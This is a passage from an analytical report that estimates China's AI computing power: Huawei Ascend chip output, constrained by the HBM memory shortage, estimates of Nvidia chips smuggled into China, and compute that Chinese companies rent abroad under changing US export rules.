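| 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
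| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM made in China | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, and the small difference probably comes from the exact speed it uses for the 910C. Its estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e, so Huawei makes about 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia. The top of Epoch AI's plausible range is 6%.

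The HBM shortage does not affect half of the chips. Before a model generates an answer, it processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei designed the 950PR for that stage and gave it memory similar to the kind in phones. This leaves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which Huawei designed for generating answers and for training.

The total of 1.5 million matches the number of Ascends that Huawei expected to ship in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. This match is limited evidence for the estimate, because Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 950PRs also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The least certain part of the estimate is the smuggled memory, which Epoch AI inferred from unusually high revenue at two distributors. It calls the result highly speculative, but only about 5% of the chips depend on it.

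Timing is a larger problem for counting compute at the end of 2026. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so many of the 320,000 may not be running until 2027. Weak demand is unlikely to delay them. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by August, and Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up.

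### Why other estimates differ

Published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four:

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | 1.5 million | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, from Chinese HBM only | – |
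| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI give very different figures for 2026, mostly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis's figure covers only chips with Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI's equivalent figure is 240,000. The rest of Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips use leftover Samsung memory, smuggled memory or slower memory. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, and it dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models.

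McGuire cites SemiAnalysis as predicting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's report gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, so he probably attached the forecast to the wrong year. He describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate and uses it only in his high case, but it is the central estimate of the two groups that counted the parts.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is harder to explain. It may describe what China could make by itself, without TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory. Patel and colleagues think it is far too low, and their case is stronger because they show where the parts came from. The department also administers the export controls, and a low figure for Huawei makes those controls look effective.

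These disagreements affect Huawei's share of computing power less than one might expect. In McGuire's high case, Huawei produces about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median case, it produces less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* quotes 4% and 2%, which match the high case, so Anthropic seems to have picked the figures more favourable to Huawei.

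SemiAnalysis's counts of Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 come to about 750,000 H100e. Adding the 220,000 H100e of H20s gives 970,000, nearly all of the roughly one million that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's ownership data. That leaves almost no room for the A100s, A800s and H800s those companies had bought earlier. Some Ascends from late 2025 may not have reached customers by then, or the ownership data may use lower figures for Huawei. If neither is true, China's share of the stock was probably somewhat more than 5%, even before adding smuggled chips.

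### Output in 2028 and 2030

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. Epoch AI projects what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In its projection, CXMT's HBM capacity rises from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and Huawei's share of it falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chipmakers expand. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much.

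On those assumptions Huawei makes about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The comparable figure for 2026 is 120,000 H100e, or 0.5%. Huawei's output grows eightfold, but its share only doubles because Nvidia's grows too:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
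| Combined advantage | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China catches up considerably on memory but falls behind on how much computing each chip does with that memory. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist through 2030, and more memory factories wouldn't change it.

The estimate of 1 million H100e for 2028 is low because it assumes that nobody smuggles memory and that Huawei makes no chips with slower memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which those companies can't legally sell to China. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided, it would make only about 11 million H100e in 2028, or 11% of Nvidia's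 output. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

CXMT's yields could also improve faster than expected. If 70% of its HBM3E chips worked instead of 25%, each wafer would provide almost three times as much memory. According to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, even small-scale production of HBM3E could help ease the shortage.

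Launching better chips sooner would help Huawei less. In September 2026 it moved the launch of its 960DT chip up to the first quarter of 2027, with a sister chip, the 960PR, due in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei's earlier roadmap gives the 960 twice the computing power of the 950. But the 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The smaller version of the 950DT, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, has a third as much. If the supply of memory is fixed, Huawei would therefore get about a third less computing power from 960DTs than from small 950DTs, unless it also makes a 960DT with less memory.

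For 2030, Epoch AI makes a much rougher estimate on optimistic assumptions. If China could start 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM, it would have 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, which is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate also assumes that the supply of dies and packaging keeps up with memory, and it depends on guesses about a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

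### Cambricon and the smaller chipmakers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute. If that share holds in 2026, all Chinese chipmakers will produce about 1.1 million H100e, including 220,000 from companies other than Huawei.

Cambricon, based in Beijing, is probably the largest of them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that it shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, that Iluvatar CoreX had shipped about 52,000 by the middle of that year, and that Biren had shipped more than 10,000. Reuters reports that Iluvatar has since doubled its shipments to ByteDance, to 100,000 in 2026. Baidu, Alibaba and several start-ups also make chips. These counts are hard to convert into H100e because the companies sell several models with very different speeds.

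Growth at these companies doesn't necessarily increase China's total. They compete with Huawei for scarce HBM, and Reuters reports that the shortage has pushed up prices at Cambricon, Iluvatar and MetaX as well. If Cambricon gets memory that would otherwise have gone to Huawei, China's output may barely change. Adding each company's production target to Huawei's would therefore overestimate the total.

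Chinese chipmakers will have produced about 1.8 million H100e over 2025 and 2026, based on SemiAnalysis's unit counts for 2025 and the same 80%. That is 15% of the almost 12 million that Chinese developers would need to add by the end of 2027 to match *AI 2027*.

### What an Ascend can do

Because H100e leaves out everything except arithmetic speed, it can be misleading for Huawei in both directions.

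Memory bandwidth makes Huawei look better. A 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth, so, like the H20, it can be worth more for running models than its H100e suggests. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2026 is 1.4% of Nvidia's by bandwidth and 0.5% by arithmetic. People could easily compare the 1.4% with the 3.8% above and conclude that bandwidth makes Huawei look worse, but the 3.8% includes chips with every kind of memory. Applying each chip's bandwidth to all 1.5 million gives about 5.6%:

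| Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's | By arithmetic | By memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips with Chinese HBM only | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| All chips | 3.8% | about 5.6% |

Huawei's chips fall further behind Nvidia's in lower-precision number formats. Epoch AI rates the 910C on 16-bit numbers because the chip can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. DeepSeek trains its models in the 8-bit format, in which an H100 is twice as fast as it is at 16 bits, so a 910C would be worth only about 0.38 H100e for that work. The 950 can use 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast at 8 bits and nearly seven times as fast at 4.

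Huawei's software further lowers the value of its chips. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, turns a developer's code into instructions for the chip. Developers often call it unstable and badly documented, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). When DeepSeek's researchers tested a 910C, they got 60% of the performance of an H100, although its rated speed is 76% of the H100's. CANN may improve, since Huawei (2026) has released it as open source and export controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to work on it. AsiaOne reports that Huawei's AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026.

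Cunningham modelled how many 950DTs it takes to replace one GB300, the version of Nvidia's B300 that comes in large racks. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, his ratios give a value for the 950DT in each kind of work:

| What is compared | 950DTs per GB300 | Value of one 950DT in H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | about 1.25 |
| Rated 8-bit speed | about 5 | about 0.5 |
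| Running models | 3 to 5 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Training frontier models | 8 to 10 | 0.25 to 0.3 |

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that his company's 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. That four-to-one ratio is within the range for running models, and it comes from a customer rather than a seller.

If these ratios applied to all of Huawei's 2026 output, the 880,000 H100e would count as 440,000 to 540,000 for training and 870,000 to 1.45 million for running models. The 1.45 million figure is too high because half of the chips are 950PRs, which have much slower memory. Someone testing a scenario could reasonably use 880,000 H100e for running AI researchers and half that for training.

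### Training on Ascend chips

The record of training on Huawei's Ascend chips is mixed but improving. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. It used Ascend chips for some of the training of its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026. Nobody has said publicly whether that included pre-training, the long first stage that uses most of the computing power, or only the later adjustments.

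Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has the best evidence that a large run is possible. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to go back to an earlier saved version. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets), but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A standard approximation gives the work involved:

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ operations

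Cunningham infers from Meituan's description of the chips' memory that they were probably 910Bs or similar. He estimates that 50,000 of them would need about 33 days, which makes the claim technically plausible. At 0.38 H100e per chip, the cluster would equal about 19,000 H100e, less than a tenth the size of xAI's Colossus in early 2025. LongCat also performs below the leading models.

Chinese developers can train large models without Nvidia, but they need considerably more time or more chips. Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, would take 49 days on 50,000 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The final run may be only a fifth of a project's total computing, and the experiments before it would also be slower. Developers with a choice still seem to prefer Nvidia for training. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s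 best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that frontier Chinese laboratories train largely on Nvidia chips and rely more on Chinese ones to run the finished models.

### Can larger systems make up for weaker chips?

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips in one rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the Huawei system has almost twice the computing power, 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It also uses 4.1 times as much electricity, but they think China can supply it because the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

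Fast connections are especially useful for models like LongCat, which consist of many specialised parts, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip less to store and compute. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told Yicai Global (*Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, 2026) that only large linked systems could overcome the limits of Chinese chipmaking. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times partly agrees, and thinks that better system design and packaging are narrowing the effective gap.

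The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192 950DTs. Huawei's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) claims that it will have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack. But that rack has 72 chips, so the SuperPoD needs 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the power. By Huawei's numbers, one of those Nvidia chips is as fast as about 17 950DTs.

Connections between thousands of chips are also less uniform. In Nvidia's rack and in the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips, so messages between distant chips have to share links that may be congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

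The main difficulty for a national total is that linking chips doesn't create more of them. Xu compares one system with another, which leaves out how many of each the companies can build. Huawei's 320,000 950DTs would fill only 39 full-sized SuperPoDs. Even in his high case, McGuire expects Huawei to make about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks. AsiaOne reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but Huawei didn't say how many chips were in each, so that number can't be converted into compute.

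Better systems can still raise the fraction of the chips' rated speed that developers actually get:

useful compute = number of chips × rated speed × fraction used

Cunningham puts the fraction at about 30% for a well-tuned training run on Ascends. If Huawei doubled it to 60% and Nvidia made no progress, Nvidia's advantage in 2026 would fall from about 26 times to 13 times. That would be a remarkable engineering achievement but would close only a small part of the gap in total compute.

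The systems argument is much stronger for a single developer than for a national total, because one company with 50,000 well-connected Ascend chips can train a large model however many the country has. The argument is also stronger for running models than for training them.

In the longer term, Huawei hopes to get around the limits of SMIC's manufacturing by stacking two or more layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. One of its scientists argues that Nvidia will soon hit the same physical limits on chip performance, according to The Next Web's *Huawei scientist says Nvidia will soon hit the same chip wall*. If so, stacking and system design would matter more than access to the finest lithography. But Huawei hasn't shown that it can solve the heat and yield problems in large chips, and its first Ascend with stacked circuits isn't due until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship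 stacked chips in 2028, made with a finer process than any available to Huawei.

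## Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about three quarters of the computing power of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and roughly a third of the compute inside China.

Nvidia publishes accounts and Huawei's parts can be traced through its suppliers, but smugglers try to leave no records. Epoch AI therefore estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China in two ways, one based on chips missing from the legal supply chain and the other on Chinese sellers. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave that supply chain and reach a buyer in China. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

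### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or found that chips were missing. The cases involve a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of that computing power.

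The 282,000 could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, because nobody detects all smuggling. The calculation corrects for both:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × fraction that reached China ÷ fraction detected

For the first correction, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then takes off about another 20% for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle of each range gives a simple version:

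| Case | Alleged or missing (H100e) | Fraction counted | Result (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 192,000 |
| After the 20% reduction | | | 154,000 |

The second correction has a much larger effect:

| Fraction of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undetected part (H100e) |
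| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 25% | 620,000 | 460,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own calculation is a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and works out the total. The median is 530,000 H100e, close to the simple version's result, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, partly because investigators detect an estimated 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects smuggled chips to be detected more often than some other illegal goods because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The upper end of its range is 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. At 60%, the simple version of the estimate gives about 260,000.

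A detection rate of 25% also multiplies every known case by four, so the total depends heavily on the Megaspeed allegation. The simple version's total falls from 620,000 to about 440,000 if none of the missing chips went to China, and rises to 790,000 if all of them did.

Multiplying the largest cases by four may be too much. An operation that handles tens of thousands of chips is more likely to attract attention than one that handles a few hundred, so investigators have probably detected a larger fraction of the chips than of the smugglers. That would put the total below 620,000. However, prosecutors can take a long time to announce a case, so some 2025 smuggling they already know about may not be public yet.

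### Counting sellers inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so sellers can look for customers fairly openly, and journalists can find these sellers. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI estimates the size of this market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells.

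For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers and between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year for each. Ranges this wide are easier to handle in ratios, and the middle of each on that scale is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

But a few very large sellers raise the average well above 1,600. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary this much, the average is about 2,700 and the total is about 200,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that reporters could find, so dividing by 0.82 gives 150,000 to 240,000 chips for the year.

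Large sellers matter even more in 2025. The Financial Times reported that one seller sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months during the H20 ban that spring and summer. At the prices in that report, this is nearly 10,000 chips, or six times a typical seller's annual sales. Epoch AI therefore raised its upper limit for sales per seller during the ban. It also widened its range for the number of sellers in 2025 to 20–200, because journalists reported fewer counts of sellers that year.

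This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years combined, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper tail is long because the method multiplies two uncertain numbers, and the total is very large if both are high.

### Why the combined estimate is 660,000

Epoch AI's combined estimate is above 615,000, the midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000, even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower figure because indictments contain specific quantities. The estimate is higher because Epoch AI averages the random draws from the two simulations instead of averaging their medians.

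A small example shows the effect. Suppose two methods each give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million with equal probability, so that each has a median of 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs of results, and their averages, in thousands, are:

300, 400, 400, 500, **650**, 650, 750, 750, 1,000

Averaging the two methods raises the median to 650,000, although each method's own median is unchanged, because a high draw from one method raises the average by more than a low draw reduces it. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer. Each method alone gives 1 million a third of the time, but the average reaches 1 million only when both methods do, which happens one time in nine. This is why Epoch AI's combined interval is narrower than the interval from either method.

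Averaging draws from the two methods is reasonable, but if each run had used one method or the other, the combined median would have been about 600,000 and the interval wider. The narrower interval also depends on the two methods' errors being independent, and the methods share some evidence. Five of the twelve cases appear in both, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may be the same ones that prosecutors say came from Supermicro.

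The ownership figure of just over 5% excludes smuggled chips, but Epoch AI (2026) added them to its ownership data on 30 April 2026. Adding 660,000 to a total from the updated data would count them twice.

### How CNAS and ChinaTalk differ

The model for the seller calculation came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. In October 2023, CNAS had guessed that only hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023).

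ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, starts with the CNAS figure and adds its own simulation for 2025:

140,000 + 312,000 = 452,000 H100e

Its 90% interval is 194,000 to 1.3 million.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 | Total H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – | – |
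| ChinaTalk | from CNAS | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 |

Estimates for 2024 differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, which are worth 0.31 H100e each, while Epoch AI assumed about a sixth. ChinaTalk counted every chip as a full H100e. With the CNAS mix, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e.

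The larger disagreement is about 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 30% more chips were smuggled than ChinaTalk does, and assumes that about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100e. ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share of Blackwells, so its average chip is worth 1.4 H100e, compared with 1.7 for Epoch AI. The number of chips and the mix of chip types each explain about half of the gap. Epoch AI's mix seems better supported, because the Supermicro indictment, the missing Megaspeed chips and the Financial Times report all involve many Blackwells.

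ChinaTalk estimated that 240,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, then raised its estimate to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Another case of that size could change any of these estimates by a similar amount.

The agreement between the three estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI uses the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers and, in most periods, for their sales. If CNAS misjudged how much the average seller sold, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

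In its own rough check, CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-card listings, which implies that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers may exaggerate their stock and different sellers may advertise the same chips.

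Smuggled chips may also be worth less than the same chips bought legally. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of them, and that it isn't clear how well other engineers can repair one.

### A check from trade records

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling without counting sellers or guessing a detection rate. Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade between the two countries in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion, which Epoch AI describes as consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips.

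The Supermicro case works out to about $18,000 per H100e, and the sales in the Financial Times report to about $23,000. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 140,000 to 180,000 H100e. That would mean a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate passed through a single country. Smuggling totals near the bottom of the 90% interval are therefore harder to believe, because they would leave little compute for all the other routes.

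The two countries' records can also disagree for innocent reasons. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it expects them to go next. A Malaysian server that a trader in Singapore resold to China could therefore appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. The records also cover ordinary servers that nobody needs to smuggle. The $3.2 billion shouldn't be added to the 660,000 H100e, because the two probably include many of the same chips.

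Shipments into Malaysia are a much poorer guide. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan sent $1.9 billion of computers there in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023. That one month equals more than half of the two-year gap. Malaysia was building large data centres, so treating all its imports as bound for China would overestimate smuggling many times over.

Counting only shipments that appear in public records has the opposite problem. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. The shipments come to about 700 H100e, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, and they are best read as proof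 that the trade exists.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro isn't a defendant and has cut ties with all three. Its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, and his trial has moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

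Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to an intermediary. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers went to China, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth there, from April and May 2025. At the average price in the case, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the 141,000 in Epoch AI's table.

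The Megaspeed case is at a much earlier stage. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the sites it inspected. The difference is the 50,000 chips that Epoch AI describes as missing. Nobody has shown publicly that they went to China. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses that held missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

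The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by the US and Malaysian governments and by Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, as China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports.

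Nvidia's account has changed. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. In November 2026 the company still described the Megaspeed claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that Huang has since told Congress that some Nvidia chips did end up in China, though he maintains that Nvidia didn't know. *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia has received subpoenas as a witness and isn't the focus of the criminal cases.

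There are good reasons not to rely on Nvidia's own counts. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found that Nvidia told US officials its partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. Malaysian records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips (about 44,000 H100e) in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. These imports suggest that Nvidia can't always tell who has its products, though they don't show that any chips went on to China.

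### Smuggling in 2026

All three estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled that year, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e. It doesn't project the trend forward, because the H20 ban caused part of the increase and prosecutors have since disrupted several large operations.

Enforcement has become stricter. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips since July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). In June 2026 it announced that it had seized 72 servers worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). US prosecutors charged six men within three weeks that spring, by CyberScoop's count. More cases don't necessarily mean more smuggling, because investigators may be detecting a larger fraction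 of it.

The largest change is the new American licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says that the Commerce Department cited the risk of diversion and that qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt. The rule came too late to affect 2026 much, but it could matter a good deal in 2027.

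Even if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, smuggled chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's compute. Another 480,000 H100e would bring the smuggled total to about 1.1 million by the end of 2026. The world already had about 44 million in July, so smuggled chips would make up at most 2.6% of the stock, down from 3.3% a year earlier. To keep their share at 3.3%, smugglers would have needed to bring in about 800,000 H100e by July, more than in the previous two years combined. Mainland asking prices for H200 servers tripled in the year to October, which suggests that smugglers brought in fewer than that. Rising demand could explain some of the increase, but prices would probably have risen less if smuggled chips had been arriving that quickly.

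## Counting compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies were probably renting between 670,000 and 1 million H100e outside China in early 2026. That makes rental at least as large a channel as smuggling, and it can give Chinese developers newer chips than they can legally buy. It is also the hardest channel to measure, because a rented chip appears in ownership data under the cloud company that bought it and in customs records under the country where it is located, while the contract showing who uses it is usually private.

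The export controls apply even when these companies buy chips for their own data centres abroad. Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that this requirement still applies. For example, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would need a licence to buy B200s for a data centre in Malaysia, but until November 2026 it could rent the same chips from a local cloud company without one.

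### What US rules allow

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring them to identify their foreign customers, but the proposal never took effect.

Congress has also tried to close the gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The Senate version would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a Chinese company rents controlled chips in an overseas data centre (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). Senators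 were then expected to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). A weaker proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

The Commerce Department acted first. Its new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the rating Dean uses to compare chips. An H100 has a rating of about 15,800:

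12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100e

That is only about 300 B200s. Data centres that share workloads over a network count as one, so a cloud company can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across linked sites.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys advanced chips abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A foreign data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 760 H100e | No licence | Licence needed, with 90 days to get one for existing services |
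| A foreign data centre provides them with less than that | No licence | No licence |
| A foreign data centre runs a Chinese company's shopping or social media recommendations | No licence | No licence |
| A Malaysian company buys advanced chips for non-Chinese customers | No licence | Licence needed |

The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban large rentals outright. Morrison Foerster also thinks the rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal.

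A rental below the threshold is small but still useful. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million H800 hours. If one H800 counts as one H100e, 760 H100e would do the same work in about five months.

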